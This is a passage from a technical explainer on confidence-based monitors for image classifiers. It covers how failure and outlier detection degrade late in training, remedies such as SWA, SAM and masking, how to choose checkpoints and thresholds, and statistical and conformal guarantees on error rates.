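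The curves are weak evidence that the monitor gets worse. Excess AURC depends heavily on a few confident mistakes, and each checkpoint of the classifier makes different mistakes, so the monitor is tested on a different set of mistakes at each epoch.

The remedies that Geifman and colleagues tested provide better evidence because they keep the final classifier's answers and change only the confidence scores, so the set of mistakes is the same in every comparison. One method sorts the images by confidence, splits them into three groups of about equal size, and uses extra labelled images to choose the best checkpoint for scoring each group. The other averages the confidence scores from 30 checkpoints, evenly spaced from 40% of the way through training to the end, and needs no extra labels.

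| Dataset | Reduction in excess AURC, one checkpoint per group | Reduction, average of 30 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2% | 21.7% |
| SVHN | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Earlier checkpoints contained information about the final classifier's mistakes that its own confidence scores had lost. The gain from averaging could come just from cancelling random differences between checkpoints, but the gain from the first method can't, because that method uses a single checkpoint for each group and the researchers tested it on images they had not used to choose the checkpoints. On ImageNet, however, this loss of information was small.

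### Accuracy rises while failure detection gets worse

Zhu and colleagues report that the failure AUROC declines in the last stages of training, which they call "reliable overfitting". In their example, a ResNet110 trained on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was still rising while the AUROC fell. They show this only as curves, without numbers, and state that it also occurs with other networks and datasets.

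Failure AUROC may fall only because the classifier has corrected its easily detected mistakes. Comparing two classifiers with almost equal accuracy reduces this problem, and the same group's tests of remedies allow this comparison.

The remedies look for a "flat minimum", a set of weights at which small changes barely raise the loss. Zhu and colleagues expect a flat minimum to separate correct answers from mistakes more clearly. If a small change in the weights cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one, its logit gap must be fairly wide. They tested two ways of finding flat minima:

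1. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights of many checkpoints from the later part of training.
2. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first shifts the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then uses the slope at the shifted point to update the original weights.

With θ for the weights, L for the loss and α for the learning rate, SAM's update is

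θ ← θ − α · ∇L(θ + ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖)

An extended version of the study, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives averages over three runs of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. The AUGRC values are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.30% | 90.13% | 0.0069 |
| SWA | 94.10% | 93.77% | 0.0052 |
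| SAM | 94.78% | 94.15% | 0.0043 |
| Both | 94.36% | 94.07% | 0.0047 |

The network trained with SWA makes slightly more mistakes than the ordinary one, about 590 in 10,000 images instead of 570, but its failure AUROC is 3.6 points higher. A smaller set of harder mistakes therefore can't explain the ordinary network's lower failure AUROC. SWA also reduces silent failures by about a quarter, averaged over coverage levels.

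In Zhu and colleagues' curves, the failure AUROC no longer drops late in training when they look for flat minima. This supports their explanation, but averaging weights also removes random variation, so flatness may not be the only reason. The gains are smaller on harder data. Combining the two methods raised the failure AUROC from 84.9% to 87.4% for ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, but only from 86.5% to 86.9% for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet.

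### Memorised examples and outlier detection

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, found a similar decline in outlier detection. This is a different group from the one that studied failure detection. Their main monitor uses the energy score, a normality score computed from all logits:

energy score = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tracked the share of outliers that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. On three sets of outliers, this share was lowest around epoch 60, partway through training, and rose afterwards. Accuracy and loss on test images were still improving, so this is the third pattern. They also found a better intermediate stage with other network designs, other learning rate schedules and CIFAR-100.

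After epoch 60, the network became more confident about both inliers and outliers, and their scores overlapped more. Zhu, Li and colleagues examined the training images that the network still misclassified at that point but learned later. Many were atypical of their class, with features such as unclear outlines or cluttered backgrounds. The researchers argue that the network memorises these images, and that the features it uses to do so also make it more confident about outliers.

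Their remedy tries to make a finished network forget the atypical images:

1. Switch off a small random share of the network's weights. Atypical images are the most sensitive to this and tend to be misclassified first.
2. Measure the average training loss of the weakened network and use it as a target, L*.
3. Train the original network further to minimise |L − L*|, where L is its own training loss. If L is below the target, this step raises it.

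A variant keeps the original weights fixed and learns which of them to switch off when computing anomaly scores. The system can then use the original network to classify inputs and the reduced one to monitor them.

| Inliers | Network | Accuracy | AUROC | Outliers accepted when 95% of inliers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 94.0% | 92.1% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | trained to forget | 92.8% | 93.7% | 33.3% |
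| CIFAR-10 | variant | 94.0% | 94.0% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 74.9% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | trained to forget | 64.6% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | variant | 74.9% | 75.6% | 72.2% |

On CIFAR-10, both versions clearly improve the monitor. On CIFAR-100, they reduce the share of accepted outliers but do not raise the AUROC, and training the network to forget lowers its accuracy by ten points. The benefit also depends on the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, forgetting reduces the accepted share from 57.1% to 41.6% for texture images, but leaves it at about 54.6% for CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the inliers.

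These results don't establish that memorisation is the cause. Holding the training loss above zero also stops the logits from growing, whichever images the network forgets, so the remedy could work by limiting overconfidence in general. *Unleashing Mask* includes a more direct test, in which the researchers trained the network further on typical and atypical images separately. They take the results as support for their view. Their method also let fewer outliers through than weight decay, early stopping or switching off random units during training, so these usual protections against overfitting were not enough to restore the monitor's earlier performance.

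### Label smoothing can harm the ranking

If larger and larger logits cause the problem, an obvious remedy is label smoothing, which changes the training targets so that the loss no longer keeps falling as the logits grow. With K classes and a smoothing strength ε, the target for the correct class is 1 − ε + ε/K instead of 1, and the target for each other class is ε/K instead of 0. For ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, above each of the others, and a larger gap raises the loss.

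Label smoothing often improves accuracy and calibration, but Zhu and colleagues found that it made failure detection much worse on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Failure AUROC, ordinary training | Failure AUROC, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 90.8% | 81.9% |
| Wide residual network | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| DenseNet | 92.9% | 84.5% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 86.0% |

On CIFAR-100, the drops were smaller, about one to two points for the first three networks. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, report a consistent drop across a wide range of large tasks and network designs. They attribute this to the way smoothing changes the slope of the training loss, which holds down the top logit more when the answer is likely to be correct than when it is likely to be wrong.

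The slope with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. Smoothing changes the targets, so it adds ε − ε/K to the slope for the correct class and −ε/K to the slope for every other class. If the top class is correct with probability c, the average addition to its slope is

ε · c − ε/K = ε · (c − 1/K)

Training moves each logit against its slope, so when smoothing adds a positive amount to the slope, it pushes the logit down. For ten classes and ε = 0.1, the added amount is 0.089 if c is 0.99 and 0.04 if c is 0.5. Smoothing therefore pushes down the top logits of reliable answers about twice as hard as those of doubtful ones, which narrows the difference that the monitor depends on. Because this change is uneven across inputs, dividing all logits by one temperature can't undo it.

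Label smoothing may still help with outliers, since it was one of two changes that together raised the AUROC for unknown classes in experiments by Vaze and colleagues. But according to Zhu and colleagues, many methods designed for outliers make correct answers on inliers less confident and therefore harder to distinguish from mistakes.

### A decline may not be permanent

A monitor's performance may also change in a more complex way than a simple rise and fall. In some experiments, a model's test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows, a pattern known as double descent. The error tends to peak when the model is just large enough to fit all its training data.

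A straight line fitted to two points shows why. The line has two parameters, so it passes through both points exactly. If the inputs are 1.0 and 1.1 and their labels are +1 and −1, the line is 21 − 20x. For an outlier at x = 3, it gives −39, an extremely confident answer that depends only on two neighbouring points having different labels. A model with more parameters than data points can fit the data in many ways, and the usual methods find a solution with small weights, whose outputs far from the data are usually less extreme.

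In *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) study whether outlier detection follows the same pattern. They define a risk based on the classifier's confidence on both training data and outliers, and derive bounds on it for a simple two-class classifier fitted by least squares to normally distributed data. The risk has an infinite peak where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.

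This result concerns the size of the model, not the length of training. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) connects the two through "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. More epochs or more parameters can raise this number. The Alignment Forum post *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* describes experiments in which the test error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose and then fell again as training continued. A monitor that gets worse after epoch 60 might therefore recover later, but these experiments measured the classifier's errors, not the monitor's quality.

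*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent often does not appear in practice, for example when engineers stop training early. In *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024), it appeared over epochs when noise dominated the training data, but not at a more moderate noise level. When the training data contained anomalies, the autoencoder's ability to detect anomalies also rose and fell more than once. An autoencoder used as a separate monitor does not change as the classifier trains, but it can still be trained for too long itself.

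### What happens to features after the training error reaches zero

Long training can also organise a classifier's features in a way that might help a monitor. In neural collapse, a state that networks approach late in training, the feature vectors of each class gather around their mean. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) explains that the class means, measured from their common centre, also become equally long and separated by equal angles, and that each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean. The cosine between any two of C centred class means is then −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes.

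*NECO* (2023) measured outliers' features at regular intervals while training a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a vision transformer for 6,000 steps. As training continued, the outliers' average feature vector moved closer to a right angle with each class mean. If an individual outlier's features are at right angles to all the class means, and so to the weight vectors, none of its logits stands out and the softmax monitor should reject it. On this evidence, training past the point of zero error could make outliers easier to detect.

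However, the measurement describes only the average outlier. If half of the outliers lean strongly towards a class mean and the other half lean equally far away from it, their average can still be at right angles to it. The classifier would still be confident about the first half. The measurement also doesn't show how AUROC changes from one checkpoint to the next, so it doesn't contradict the decline reported in *Unleashing Mask*.

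The two results may also apply to different kinds of score. Geifman and colleagues, and both groups led by Zhu, observed declines mainly with softmax or energy scores, which depend on the logits. Krumpl and colleagues likewise found that MixUp and CutMix harmed logit-based monitors most. *NECO* instead builds a new monitor from the geometry of the features. A team whose softmax monitor gets worse late in training could therefore test a feature-based score on the same checkpoints before deciding that the classifier has trained for too long.

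## Choosing a checkpoint and a threshold

A team that trains a classifier for 200 epochs may end up with 20 checkpoints, several candidate monitors and a free choice of threshold for each. It can't settle these one at a time, because each checkpoint needs its own threshold and the best checkpoint depends on how many inputs the system can afford to reject. The following procedure settles them together:

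1. Fix the highest acceptable error rate among accepted inputs and the highest acceptable rejection rate, and state the mix of inputs to which they apply.
2. Split the labelled data that the classifier has not trained on into a validation set and a test set, and put the test set aside.
3. Save a checkpoint every few epochs.
4. At each checkpoint, refit the monitor and set a new threshold.
5. Compare the monitored systems on the validation set and choose one.
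6. Test the chosen checkpoint and threshold once on the test set. If the system fails and the team changes anything, the next attempt needs new test data.

Some combinations of minimum coverage and maximum error rate are impossible even with a perfect monitor. A classifier with accuracy a can cover at most a / (1 − r) of its inputs at an error rate of r. With 86% accuracy and an error limit of 1%, coverage can be at most 86.9%, so a team that needs 90% has to improve the classifier first.

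### Why an old threshold stops working

Suppose a classifier gives the same answers on 1,000 validation images at epochs 100 and 150, with 900 right and 100 wrong. Between the two epochs, its confidence rises and every anomaly score halves. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the failure AUROC stays the same.

| Checkpoint | Threshold | Mistakes rejected | Correct answers rejected | Rejection rate | Error rate among accepted inputs |
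|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 100 | 0.30 | 70 | 80 | 15% | 3.5% |
| Epoch 150 | 0.30 (old) | 40 | 20 | 6% | 6.4% |
| Epoch 150 | 0.15 (refitted) | 70 | 80 | 15% | 3.5% |

With the old threshold, silent failures double from 30 to 60. A team that tracks only AUROC would see no change. Storing the threshold as a percentile, such as "reject the highest 15% of validation scores", keeps the rejection rate steady across checkpoints, but the team still needs to check the error rate because the ranking may have changed. Other monitor settings, such as those of ODIN and OpenMax, can also go out of date.

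Thresholds set on training images may not suit new images either. The outlier monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* rejects a runway picture if any of four image properties is more extreme than a cut-off fitted to the training images. The paper gives 1% as an example cut-off. Cutting off 1% at both ends of all four ranges should reject at most about 8% of images like the training images, but the monitor rejected 19% of the test images. Some of those showed approaches outside the intended operating conditions, which may explain part of the difference.

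### Four ways to pick the winner

The table shows four invented checkpoints of one classifier. At each checkpoint, some of the correct answers score below every mistake, and the rest mix randomly with the mistakes. Bold marks the best value in each column.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC | Coverage at 1% error | Coverage at 3% error | Coverage at 4.5% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
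| 60 | 86% | **0.94** | 0.0170 | 77.0% | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 120 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.0070 | **82.3%** | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| 160 | 95% | 0.90 | **0.0060** | 79.8% | **88.8%** | 96.9% |
| 200 | **95.5%** | 0.85 | 0.0075 | 72.2% | 85.8% | **100%** |

Choosing by accuracy gives epoch 200, which is right only if the error limit is so loose that the system hardly needs a monitor. Choosing by failure AUROC gives epoch 60, where the monitor separates mistakes from correct predictions well but the classifier makes about three times as many mistakes as at epoch 200. Choosing by AUGRC, the rate of silent failures averaged over coverage levels, gives epoch 160. This is reasonable for a team that doesn't yet know its coverage, but with an error limit of 1%, the system accepts more inputs at epoch 120.

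If the team can state an error limit, it should choose the checkpoint with the greatest coverage at that limit. For a limit of 10%, this means choosing by Cov10. The validation set must then contain outliers in about the proportion expected in use, and the team must decide which answers on outliers count as wrong. Choosing by outlier AUROC avoids these decisions, but it doesn't account for the classifier's mistakes on inliers.

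AUROC and Cov10 can also rank monitors differently in real results. For DenseNet-121 with Tiny ImageNet outliers, Henriksson and colleagues report a higher AUROC for ODIN than for the softmax monitor but a lower Cov10 (49.3% against 50.1%). The difference in Cov10 is small, and there are doubts about how they calculated coverage.

### If no checkpoint meets the limits

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study the gap between a system's accuracy at each coverage level and the accuracy that a perfect ranking would give. They trace it to five sources, each with its own remedy:

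| Source of the gap | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Inputs that are ambiguous or have unreliable labels | more or repeated labels, training that tolerates label errors |
| A classifier too simple for the task | a larger network, or distillation from one |
| Scores that rank the answers badly | several networks combined, or a separate model that predicts mistakes |
| Too little validation data | more validation data |
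| Incomplete training, or different inputs in use | better optimisation, adaptation to the new inputs |

Rescaling the scores is usually not enough to close the gap. In tests with three networks on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while combining five separately trained networks reduced it most. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against histogram binning, a calibration method that gives all scores within a range the same value. With ten such values, a threshold can produce only a handful of rejection rates, and the monitor can't rank inputs that share a value.

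The paper also states that the gap never exceeds the sum of these sources, but its published definitions don't support this. Suppose a two-class classifier always answers "yes", and for every input the right answer is "no" with 90% probability. At 10% coverage the gap is 0.9, yet the definitions give 0.1 for ambiguity and zero for both the classifier's limits and its ranking. The list is therefore more useful for diagnosing the gap than for calculating it.

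### Using an earlier checkpoint for the score

The system can also take its answer from one checkpoint and its anomaly score from an earlier one. This may help, since Geifman and colleagues found that earlier checkpoints can hold information about the final classifier's mistakes that its confidence scores no longer reflect.

The score must refer to the answer that the system will use. If the later checkpoint answers "dog" and the earlier one gives "cat" a probability of 99%, the earlier checkpoint's top probability is not evidence that "dog" is correct. The monitor should use the earlier checkpoint's probability for "dog" instead.

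The main drawback is having to run two networks on every input, which roughly doubles the computation and memory. Averaging scores from 30 checkpoints takes 30 runs, which may be acceptable for a tissue scan but not for a car's camera. Averaging the checkpoints' weights produces a single network that needs no extra computation or memory in use, so it is worth trying first.

Letting the answer and the score come from different checkpoints also makes the best result more likely to be due to luck, because 20 checkpoints give 210 ways to pair an answer with a score from the same or an earlier checkpoint.

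### How chance affects the comparison

A TPR measured on m mistakes has a margin of error, at 95% confidence, of about

1.96 · √(TPR · (1 − TPR) / m)

A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 validation images, and one with 99% accuracy makes about 100. For a TPR of 95%, the margin of error is 1.9 percentage points with 500 mistakes and 4.3 points with 100. Comparisons between monitors therefore become noisier as the classifier improves. To restore the 1.9-point margin at 99% accuracy, the team would need 50,000 images.

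The difference between two checkpoints is even less certain. If the team measured them on separate sets of images, the margins on that difference would be 2.7 and 6.0 points. Using the same images usually reduces the noise, because the same difficult cases affect both scores. The team can then resample the validation set with replacement several hundred times and count how often the better checkpoint stays ahead. If the order keeps changing, the team can't tell from these data which checkpoint is better.

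These formulas assume the images are independent, but images from the same place or the same drive often resemble each other. The runway study split its data by runway because a random split would have put nearly identical images in both the training and validation sets. Its validation set has 1,458 images but only five runways, so it provides less evidence about a new runway than 1,458 independent images would.

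Picking the checkpoint with the best validation result tends to overstate its performance. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true TPR of 95%, and the team measures each on 100 mistakes. If the measurement errors were independent, the best of the 20 would show a TPR of about 98.6% on average. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but the chosen checkpoint's validation TPR is still likely to be too high. A high result is especially suspect if the checkpoints on either side do much worse.

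Tuning a monitor on the outliers used to test it causes the same bias. It also fits the settings to that kind of outlier, which is a second bias that more images of the same kind can't remove. For example, an ODIN setting may work well on house numbers because of their plain backgrounds but fail on fog, and a test on new pictures of house numbers wouldn't reveal this. A team with three outlier collections can tune on two, test on the third, and repeat this for each collection. The worst of the three results is a more cautious estimate of performance on unknown outliers than the average.

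### What zero errors can prove

Suppose the monitor accepts n test inputs and the classifier gets all of them right. If the true error rate on accepted inputs were b, this would happen with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives b ≈ 3/n, so with 95% confidence the error rate is at most about 3/n. For 3,000 accepted inputs, the bound is about 0.1%.

This bound does not hold if the team picked the checkpoint from 20 on the same data, because one of the 20 may have had no errors by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of checkpoints, so the bound becomes ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n. If the team also tries 50 monitor settings at each checkpoint, there are 1,000 candidates and the bound is about 9.9/n.

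Testing on fresh data avoids the correction for choosing among several checkpoints. A team with 6,000 accepted inputs and no errors could use all of them to choose among 20 checkpoints and claim an error rate of at most 6/6,000, or 0.1%. If it instead chose with half the inputs and tested on the other half, the bound would be 3/3,000, which is the same. With more than 20 candidates, the fresh test gives the better bound, and it stays valid even if the team loses count of how many it has tried.

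### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Most systems will accept some mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a way to set the threshold so that the error rate among accepted inputs stays below a target with high probability. It works for any classifier and any confidence score:

1. Sort a set of labelled images by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle, and count the accepted images, m, and the errors among them, k.
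3. Find the largest error rate b that is still compatible with so few errors, by solving Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ′.
4. If b is below the target, try accepting more images. Otherwise, accept fewer.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The sum in the third step is the probability of seeing at most k errors, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ′, the case above. The number of thresholds the search tests is about log₂ of the number of images. For 5,000 images that is 13, so δ′ is the permitted chance of failure divided by 13.

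Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on a VGG16 network with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. With a target error rate of 1%, the system covered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it covered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong.

The published guarantees, however, appear too strong for the stated confidence of 99.9%. For the 1% target, the system accepted about 3,911 of the images used to set the threshold and got 31 of them wrong. Solving the equation for these counts gives a bound of about 1.3% at 99.9% confidence, or 1.5% after dividing the 0.1% failure probability by 13. The published bound of 0.99% corresponds to a confidence of only about 88%. The measured error rates are still good evidence that rejecting inputs works, but guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9%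 confidence would require lower coverage.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The rate of silent failures among all inputs qualifies, because raising the rejection rate can never add one. With n labelled inputs and a limit of α, the method chooses the least strict threshold for which

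(silent failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine silent failures. The calculation adds one to the count of failures in case the next input is a failure.

The average covers both the next input and the random choice of labelled inputs, so the result at a particular threshold may exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding tumours in images, with a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed, and repeated the calculation for 1,000 random splits of the data. The mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large fraction of the splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of this spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images. A team that will set one threshold and use it for years may prefer the guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv, which bounds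 the chance of choosing a threshold whose result exceeds the limit.

The original method does not cover the error rate among accepted inputs, because rejecting a correct answer raises that rate. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to this case. For a limit of 10%, each accepted mistake counts as +0.9 and each accepted correct answer as −0.1, and the total must not be above zero. The guarantee then depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled input is left out. The threshold hardly moves if the monitor ranks answers well, but it can move a long way if the error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of thresholds.

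Angelopoulos tested this with a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, using 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. The correction, estimated by repeatedly resampling the data, was only 0.006. It raised accuracy among accepted images from just below 90% to slightly above. Learn then Test, a stricter method that limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold, accepted fewer images. Angelopoulos leaves open whether the resampling estimate has a guarantee of its own.

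### When the inputs change

All these guarantees require the labelled inputs and the inputs in use to come from the same source. Suppose a threshold keeps silent failures at 1%, and then a camera fault affects 5% of images. If half the affected images cause silent failures, the overall rate rises to 0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 50%, or about 3.5%. More labelled images from before the fault wouldn't have prevented this increase.

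A new threshold may not be enough, because the ranking can get worse too. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images from a different hospital. The more the inputs changed, the further accuracy at a given coverage fell below what a perfect ranking would achieve.

If the team knows how the mix of inputs will change, it can reweight the labelled data. Suppose night images make up 1% of the labelled set but 20% of the inputs after deployment. Each night image then gets a weight of 20, and each day image a weight of about 0.8. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds if the weights are correct and the relation between images and labels has not changed.

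In a set of 1,000 images, however, only ten would be night images, and a single error among them would count as 20. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require more labelled data, and that capping them generally biases the estimate. If the team has to estimate the weights, a guarantee for a limited sample needs further work. Reweighting can't help with conditions missing from the labelled set, because the set has no examples of them to weight.

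An operator can watch the rejection rate without labels. If it rises from 15% in validation to 25% in use, something has changed. A steady rate does not prove safety, though, since the classifier may be confidently wrong on the new inputs.

### Requirements in safety standards

ISO 21448 is a car-industry standard for hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as a detector misreading a scene. Henriksson and colleagues describe its 2019 edition, which divides situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown unsafe and unknown safe. Developers are meant to shrink both unsafe groups by discovering unknown hazards and then reducing the known ones. The researchers argue that this process should lead to a requirement for a monitor wherever unfamiliar images are a hazard, but that it remains unclear how to set numerical requirements for learned components.

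A validation set can measure performance only on known kinds of input, so adding a separate outlier monitor can be worthwhile even if it catches few of the classifier's mistakes in validation.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* cites 2024 guidance from the European aviation regulator, EASA. The guidance defines an "operational design domain" as the conditions under which a learned component is designed to work, including the environment, location and time of day. According to the paper, EASA also recommends training data that represent this domain and stresses the need to detect outliers.

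An error limit therefore means little without a stated domain, and the data have to match that domain. The runway researchers found that only 64% of 12,212 training images were within the range of positions and angles in a normal approach, and they removed the rest. If a team set its threshold on validation images with the same flaw, about a third of those images would show approaches that the system was not designed for.
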